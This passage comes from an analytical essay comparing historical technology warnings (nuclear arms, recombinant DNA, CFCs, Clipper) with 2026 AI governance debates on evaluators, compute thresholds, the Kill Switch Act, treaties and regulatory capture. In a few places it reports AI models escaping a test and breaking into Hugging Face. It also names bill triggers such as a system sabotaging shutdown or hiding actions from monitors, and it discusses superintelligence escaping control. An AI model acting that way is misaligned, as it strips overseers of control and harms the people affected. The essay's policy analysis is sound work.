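Gusterson tests the assumption by applying arguments against new nuclear states to the old ones. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a Washington official said he did not see how it would grow more rice. Gusterson replies that in the 1990s the United States spent 4 per cent of its national income on its military, compared with India's 2.8 per cent, and that it too had homeless and poor people. Other commentators feared that Indian and Pakistani leaders would have only minutes to react to a missile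 because their countries were so close, whereas the superpowers had had half an hour. But the superpowers could have less time than that, because Soviet and American submarines could fire from near each other's coasts.

These comparisons weaken the claim that the five recognised nuclear states are specially fit to hold the weapons. But each new arsenal still adds some chance of an accident or a war, even if its owners are as careful as the Americans. Gusterson's criticism therefore supports disarming the five at least as well as it supports arming anyone else. Disarmament was half of the treaty's bargain, yet all five still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years after the treaty took effect.

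It is hard to judge whether Baruch's warning was right. The arms race happened, with the number of bombs rising from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, but the world was not destroyed. Some more specific forecasts were wrong, such as the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow's 1960 claim that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Eighty years without a nuclear war is evidence against the view that one was nearly inevitable, but it is compatible with a serious risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the world would still have about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years.

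### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. Nobody had fallen ill from this kind of work, and nobody knew whether anyone would, but in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that worried the group most, such as giving bacteria new toxins or genes from tumour viruses.

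About 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and some journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to end the moratorium for most experiments and to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines. The guidelines were binding on institutions that took NIH money and voluntary for companies.

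The scientists who raised the alarm thus kept much of the authority over the response. They had delayed their own work, which makes it hard to see the warning as a grab for power. But they left biological weapons and most of the ethical questions off the agenda at Asilomar. Congress considered tougher laws in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, and many biologists lobbied against them.

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the more hazardous recombinant DNA experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976. The city council obtained a temporary halt to such work and asked a board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to study the question. After months of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this law. The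 Cambridge case suggests that ordinary people can judge a technical danger carefully when they have time, access to experts and the power to refuse.

Evidence soon made the danger look smaller. Infectious disease specialists concluded in 1977 that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Government scientists then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and reported in 1979 that they were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules around the same time, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

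Financial interests mainly favored looser rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974 and, with the University of California, eventually earned more than $200 million from it. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. The chance to profit gave people a reason to call the research safe, but the results of the mouse experiments did not depend on their assurances, and decades of work under looser rules have produced no epidemic.

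The NIH, which collected no fines from biologists, also found it easier to retreat than Guinea's forestry service did.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the gases that then cooled refrigerators and propelled the contents of spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

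Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, causing skin cancer and damaging crops.

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest CFC producer. It called the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer unproven, but promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked less likely. American producers and users of CFCs also formed an alliance to oppose more limits.

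In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40 per cent. In September 1986 DuPont came out in support of international limits on CFCs. By then it was also saying that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

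DuPont did not yet fully support controls on CFCs. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. In this case control followed the evidence. Governments strengthened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

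The warning that CFCs would damage the ozone layer was right. Measurements from aircraft over Antarctica in 1987 linked the ozone hole to chlorine, and concentrations of the main CFCs later declined as production stopped. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

DuPont nevertheless stood to gain. CFCs were cheap and many companies could make them. The substitutes were harder to make and cost more, so few people would have bought them while CFCs remained legal. An international treaty, unlike an American law, would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors.

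Anyone who judged the science by DuPont's interests would have been misled. The company had a reason to deny the danger for more than a decade and later had a reason to acknowledge it, but the chemistry was the same throughout. Two academic chemists with no substitute to sell first warned of the danger, and British scientists in Antarctica supplied the most alarming measurements.

It is harder to tell how much DuPont's commercial interests influenced the company. The evidence grew stronger at about the same time as the substitutes became plausible, so the dates alone don't show which motive mattered more. Commercial interest did affect the remedy. Some of the substitutes, including the hydrofluorocarbons that DuPont sold, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

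### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had designed it around a secret algorithm. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decode the conversation. The White House warned that terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals could use encryption to escape surveillance.

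These threats were not catastrophic risks, so Clipper fits the comparison less well than the other cases. The argument for it was similar, though, in that some private users were dangerous, so none could be left with unbreakable codes and the state should hold a copy of everyone's keys.

Buying a Clipper phone was voluntary, but the government bought thousands and restricted the export of other strong encryption. Few private customers wanted one. Civil liberties groups objected to surveillance, and software companies said the export restrictions would drive foreign customers to their competitors.

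In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the chip. The chip attached a block of data to each call so that investigators could find the right key, with a 16-bit checksum meant to prevent tampering. There are only 65,536 possible 16-bit checksums, so a user could try fake blocks until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could not use the block to recover the key. A criminal could do this or buy a different device. In the inequality, *q* was hardly lower than *p* for the people the government most wanted to hear, while everyone else would be worse off because the state held their keys.

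The administration gave up on Clipper by 1996. It tried for several more years to get companies to store keys in other ways, then largely relaxed its export restrictions in 2000.

Criminals did use encryption, as the government had predicted, but for a long time it obstructed wiretaps less than officials had feared. American courts began collecting national figures on encryption in wiretaps in 2001, and until the report for 2012 they recorded no case in which it had kept investigators from the content. The figures probably understate the difficulty, because investigators may not request wiretaps they expect to be useless, and the count leaves out locked phones. Police agencies have since asked again for guaranteed access. The government dropped Clipper because the scheme was unpopular and technically weak, before there was much evidence about the threat.

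### The four cases together

| Technology | What people feared | Who gained authority | Who profited | Was the warning right? | Did control follow the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | An arms race and nuclear war | Five recognised nuclear states, after a world authority failed | Holders of weapons and secrets | Right about the arms race; unsettled about destruction | Very little |
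| Recombinant DNA | New diseases from altered bacteria | Scientists, the NIH and one city council | Universities and biotechnology firms, mostly from looser rules | Danger much smaller than feared | Yes, rules loosened |
| CFCs | Loss of the ozone layer | Governments, by treaty | DuPont and other makers of substitutes | Yes | Yes, rules tightened |
| Encryption | Criminals beyond the reach of wiretaps | Police and intelligence agencies, briefly | Few, as the chip hardly sold | Partly, and later than feared | No, the scheme failed for other reasons |

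These are famous episodes, picked because they differ from one another, so they cannot show how often warnings about technology come true. Even if the four cases had been drawn at random, counting two of the warnings as right, which is debatable, would give a usual 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 93 per cent for the share of correct warnings.

Zaidi and Dafoe make a similar point about the Baruch Plan alone. Because it is a single case and one shock could have changed the result, they recommend studying how people made decisions more than how the episode ended. They also list reasons AI may be different, including the leading role of private companies and the greater difficulty of verifying what anyone is doing.

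The case of the ozone layer alone disproves the claims that alarms about technology are always false and that a warning must be false if a company makes money from the response.

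## What outside control of AI is defended by warnings of catastrophe?

The warnings about bombs, altered bacteria, CFCs and encryption each concerned one technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes a more general argument that also covers technologies not yet invented. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

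Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If a government had closed its physics departments, the unemployed physicists would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. The police could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries, and a few people among millions would have destroyed a city for ransom, out of hatred or to see what happened.

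The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so the hypothesis can be true even if no technology threatens extinction.

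Bostrom argues that if any individual could destroy a city, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack in preparation. He imagines a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones whose recordings are analysed by software and reviewed by officers. He estimates that giving one to everyone in the world, at $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Domestic policing would not help where the danger came from governments. If a new weapon gave a great advantage to whoever struck first, even peaceful states would have reason to strike, and only an authority able to restrain states could stop them. In a note, Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could have a similar structure, because a careful developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. He concludes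 that a general ability to survive technologies this dangerous would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis supports more surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to its probability of being true. He does not say whether this support outweighs the reasons against such measures, which include the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He would start with partial measures, such as closer monitoring of certain biology laboratories.

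Of the four premises, he argues for the danger, the unfitness of present arrangements, and the urgency, since a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only hours of warning. He says much less about who would be fit to run the system. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would suffice. Someone who accepts the whole argument could therefore support either a world parliament or an empire.

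AI only partly resembles the easily made bomb. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which few companies can make, so at that stage AI is more like uranium than glass. An open-weight model is more like glass, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Most proposals for controlling AI therefore concentrate on training and release, when there are only a few companies to watch.

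### Evaluators and auditors

The first of the three steps Amodei proposed in September 2026 transfers relatively little authority, because the company would still make the decisions. Embedded evaluators would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. They would begin work when the company agreed or a law required it. The step is a response to self-improving AI and to attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

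*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, calls Anthropic's commitment to this step excellent but says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed that the law require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from seeking out a lenient one.

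President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The checks are meant to address cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems nobody meant them to enter. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

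The accord is a weak form of outside control, because each company can choose its own auditor and can leave without breaking a law. Amodei, whose company signed it, wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### What companies withhold from the public

Developers also exercise control by judging the dangers of their own systems and deciding what their customers may use. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the largest version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released progressively larger versions, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

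Companies have since made such decisions more systematic. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards when its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk responded to the September essay by saying research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

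Musk's suggestion addresses misuse by customers. It does little about a model that escapes its developer's control before release, and one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still in internal testing. If companies keep developing models at the same speed but release them later, they also widen the gap between what their models can do and what outsiders know, which makes evaluators inside the company more important.

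### Thresholds and off switches

Governments could examine AI models before their public release. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for this, apparently because of the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, that the government should be able to intervene when a company deploys a system that poses significant risks.

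Compulsory rules must specify which models they cover. Nobody can yet measure directly how dangerous a model is, so most legislators set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Utah's HB 286 bill set its threshold at 10²⁶. The strictest limit is in a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, which would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the price of the computing instead.

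To compare these thresholds, suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2.50 an hour and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $170 million.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Rough cost of reaching it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations | $2 million | The training is forbidden |
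| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | $17 million | The developer must assess and reduce risks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing (about 6 × 10²⁵ operations) | $100 million | The developer must be able to shut the model down when ordered |
| Utah's HB 286 | 10²⁶ operations | $170 million | Large developers must publish a safety plan and report incidents |

As technology improves, models below these thresholds will become more capable. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing over time, and proposes reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing them with tests of what a model can do. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is in dollars, so it also depends on the price of computing. If that price halves, a developer can use twice as many operations before the Act applies, even though the same number of operations may by then produce a more capable model.

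The EU's rules are already law, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can seek exemption from the stricter rules by arguing that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

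The Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers over AI systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary could act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, pursued a goal its developer never intended, or caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. The secretary could order the company to limit access, disable one capability or, in serious cases, shut the whole system down. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives officials no direct means of doing so. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but the request would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a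 day.

The bill's sponsors were responding to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have applied to it. Its emergency provisions mostly cover behaviour outside controlled testing, and the models in the attack had escaped from a test. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which seems to leave out unreleased models.

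Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, who doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable for an attack that lasts minutes, and an order to the developer wouldn't affect copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. But a faulty system might run on its developer's servers for weeks, and an order could stop it. His objection about minimum standards applies to almost any safety rule, and it doesn't show that companies would do more without one.

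American politicians also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, uses Utah's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, outlined a new version on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand. CCIA, which supports a single national standard, claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, an estimate based on the group's own assumptions.

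Utah's bill failed after the White House told the state's senate leader in February that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, plans to bring it back. He argues that states should keep authority over matters such as children's online safety and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

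Warnings of catastrophe tend to support federal control over state control in this dispute, because a disaster would not be confined to Utah. That is a good reason for a national rule, but a weaker reason to forbid Utah from adding its own, especially while Congress has passed nothing comparable. Neither House bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the current one passes them first.

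### Treaties and bans

Most of these rules would let companies build more capable models as long as they took precautions. In November, Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors without people, but he still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay, he suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He presents pacing as a response to a dangerous period but gives no test for when that period will be over.

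Critics who fear extinction think this is far too little. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI argued in response to the June essay that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, because restricting its deployment would not prevent a catastrophe. If a superintelligent system could escape from the laboratory that built it, a regulator who acted only when the company asked permission to sell it would be too late.

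Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty for a worldwide limit on AI development, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips and checked how their owners used them. Groups of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. The treaty would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer, since better methods would let people do more with fewer chips. It would limit training to 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside estimates give for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

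This is the AI proposal that most resembles Bostrom's combination of global governance and close surveillance, though it would monitor chips and researchers rather than everyone. It also faces the difficulties of the Baruch Plan, because each country would have to trust the inspectors before it knew whether its rivals were complying. The limits would stay in place until AI could be developed without the dangers the draft describes. The proposal concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

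In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. These are unusually clear conditions for ending a restriction, but they could be very hard to meet, because scientists who disagree about whether the danger exists may never agree that it has passed.

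Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bans on superintelligence among the measures gaining support from both parties in Congress, but describes the outcome as uncertain because government is divided. Legislators who wanted a ban would have to define superintelligence, and Trump has made the word harder to use. On the day of the accord, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. On the broadest reading, a ban on superintelligence would cover even ordinary AI, such as a chatbot on a government website.

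### The warning about China

According to a competing risk narrative, China may build the most powerful AI first and use it to dominate other countries. On this view, the race makes the danger of national defeat urgent, and those who would slow American companies down are unfit to be in charge. Alberto quotes Trump as replying to the call for pacing that "whoever wins AI wins". In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to keep the United States ahead and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities.

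The same warning also supports more government control. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. It suggested multi-year government contracts for leading AI and data centre companies. No official American body has come closer to proposing a single state-led project. The commission did not say when the government would give up its new role.

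Supporters of export controls apply the warning to other countries. Amodei supports three bills that would restrict China's access to advanced chips, and The Indian Express reports that he also wants stronger protection against the theft of models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to put tighter controls in the year-end defence bill, after new scrutiny of how the chipmaker Nvidia's products might be reaching China. Companies also use the warning to choose their customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to businesses with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

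People can thus use one fear to oppose a speed limit in California and to support a trade barrier against Shanghai. These positions are compatible, but the first depends on a trade-off that its supporters often leave unstated. Let *a* be the amount by which a domestic limit lowers the probability of an AI disaster, and *b* the amount by which it raises the probability that China takes the lead. If the losses are *L*₁ and *L*₂, and *C* is again the cost of the control itself, the limit is worth having only if

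*a* × *L*₁ > *b* × *L*₂ + *C*.

The warning about China is a claim that *b* × *L*₂ is large. The size of *b* depends on how far ahead the United States is and on whether China would slow down too. Amodei thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, while thezvi thinks it leaves even more room and that there are ways to manage the risk that China would use a pause to push ahead. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country capable of building such systems. If China joined a pause and others could verify it, *b* might be close to zero, so the warning is a much stronger objection to slowing down alone than to a treaty.

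Export controls are meant to lower *b* by preserving the lead, which would make domestic limits safer. They also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Amodei wants to keep them while seeking China's cooperation on safety. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

The argument for racing also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If Amadori is right that superintelligent AI would escape its developers' control, an American victory would cause the same disaster as a Chinese one, perhaps sooner. Someone who thinks developers can control such systems has more reason to worry about which country builds it first.

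## Do the warnings profit the AI companies that issue them?

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei published the essay in which he asks Congress for a speed limit on self-improving AI. Some critics explain this odd combination as regulatory capture, because the warnings may lead to rules that rich companies can afford and newcomers cannot. Others explain it as advertising, because a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful.

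The laws that the companies have sought are the best evidence on whether their warnings serve regulatory capture. The charge that the warnings are advertising depends on how investors and customers respond to alarm, which is harder to observe.

### How regulation can serve the regulated

The capture charge rests on an argument that the economist George Stigler made in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He proposed that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit, whereas people commonly assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. A rule that raises prices a little costs each customer too little to be worth lobbying against, but it may be worth millions to each of the few firms it protects, so the firms organise and the customers don't. He thought an industry with political influence would ask the state to keep out new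 competitors as well as to give it money. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules are easy to defend in public. Baptists in the American South campaigned against Sunday alcohol sales because they sincerely thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politicians. The two groups did not need to conspire. An AI company could play both roles, believing its warnings while profiting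 from the rules that result.

*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from the partisan newsletter Malone News, offers the American meat inspection law of 1906 as a precedent. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants. But the largest packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it reopened European markets that had restricted American meat. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay the inspectors, and they succeeded in having the Treasury pay. Their smaller competitors had to comply with the federal requirements too.

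David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since 2025. According to Freedom Bunker, a website sympathetic to him, he said on the *All-In* podcast in May of that year that mass unemployment and AI beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic exaggerated them for headlines and had an agenda. By October he was accusing Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an organisation that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that the delays would let China win. When Amodei published the November essay, Sacks answered that the capture "could not be more obvious" and contrasted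 Amodei's words with his lobbyists' actions.

Sacks also has an interest, since venture capitalists like him invest in the young companies that heavy regulation would hurt. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), judged that Sacks's 2025 attack was wrong about motive and that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". On Yandle's account, they could be sincere and still end up with a law that suits them.

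The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* extends the charge to the proposed evaluators. Amodei has suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. An agreed slowdown could also benefit the leading companies, because each would spend less on racing the others and they would stay in roughly their present order.

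### A $5 million audit

If a law made every AI developer pay $5 million a year for a safety audit, the fee would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller company might have to lay off engineers instead of hiring them. The audit could be honest and useful and still protect the larger company from competition.

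Anthropic answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in the laws it has supported. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only companies that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The $50 million company would therefore normally pay nothing.

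But the exemption depends on audits being cheap. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. Nobody has proposed that a law require so much, but the figure gives an idea of what close supervision of a leading developer might cost.

| Yearly revenue | $5 million audit, no exemption | $5 million audit, exemption below $500 million | $200 million contract, same exemption |
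|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| $50 million | 10% | Nothing | Nothing |

The exemption removes most of the problem if the audit is cheap, but if it is expensive, the exemption moves the barrier from start-ups to medium-sized companies, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders soon. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a similar objection in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that if rules apply only to the leading developers, those developers will write them, and later arrivals will have to accept them.

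The research test, by contrast, would cover a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $2 billion to spend on research. The audit would cost the company 10 per cent of its revenue but only a quarter of one per cent of its research budget, so the expense would hardly keep it out of the market.

Another way to lower the barrier would be for taxpayers to pay for the evaluators, as in the meatpackers' arrangement. A company's size would then matter much less, and the evaluators would have less reason to please the companies they inspect. But the public would be paying for safety checks on some of the richest companies in the world.

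### What the companies supported, opposed and spent

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally supporting it. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic publicly backed SB 53, a California law that requires developers to disclose their safety practices. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) describes this record alongside an accusation from the Center for AI Safety that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

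Some of Anthropic's positions are hard to explain as a bid for convenient rules. In June 2025, Republicans in Congress wanted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have suited a company that wanted only to avoid state laws. Amodei opposed the ban as "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*.

Open-weight models are a harder case because they compete with the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and a start-up can build on them without paying either company. In July 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter supporting permissive rules for open-weight models. Anthropic refused, citing the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* treats the refusal as a sign that the company wants control of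 the technology. Amodei says he does not want to ban such models, but mandatory testing could restrict them, and Anthropic would profit if it did. The letter is also evidence against the idea that the leading companies are jointly using fear to shut out competitors, since open-weight models would be an obvious target and most of those companies supported permissive rules for them.

OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license and test powerful AI models. On 9 September 2026 the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four California bills. Malone News emphasizes the heading of his final section, "Use the window". The heading shows political opportunism, though campaigners for any cause try to act while the public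 is paying attention.

The best evidence that AI companies use the warnings for their own benefit is a bill that Anthropic drafted and showed privately to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained it in October 2026. The draft would require independent evaluation of the most powerful models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that it would also override state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and that officials could stop a model only by convincing a federal judge that it posed an imminent danger. The draft would let companies pay their auditors directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

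Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers' proposals but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that developers would write their own safety standards and could relax them, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi wrote that the company looked "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than concerned with making sure the government could enforce them against everyone.

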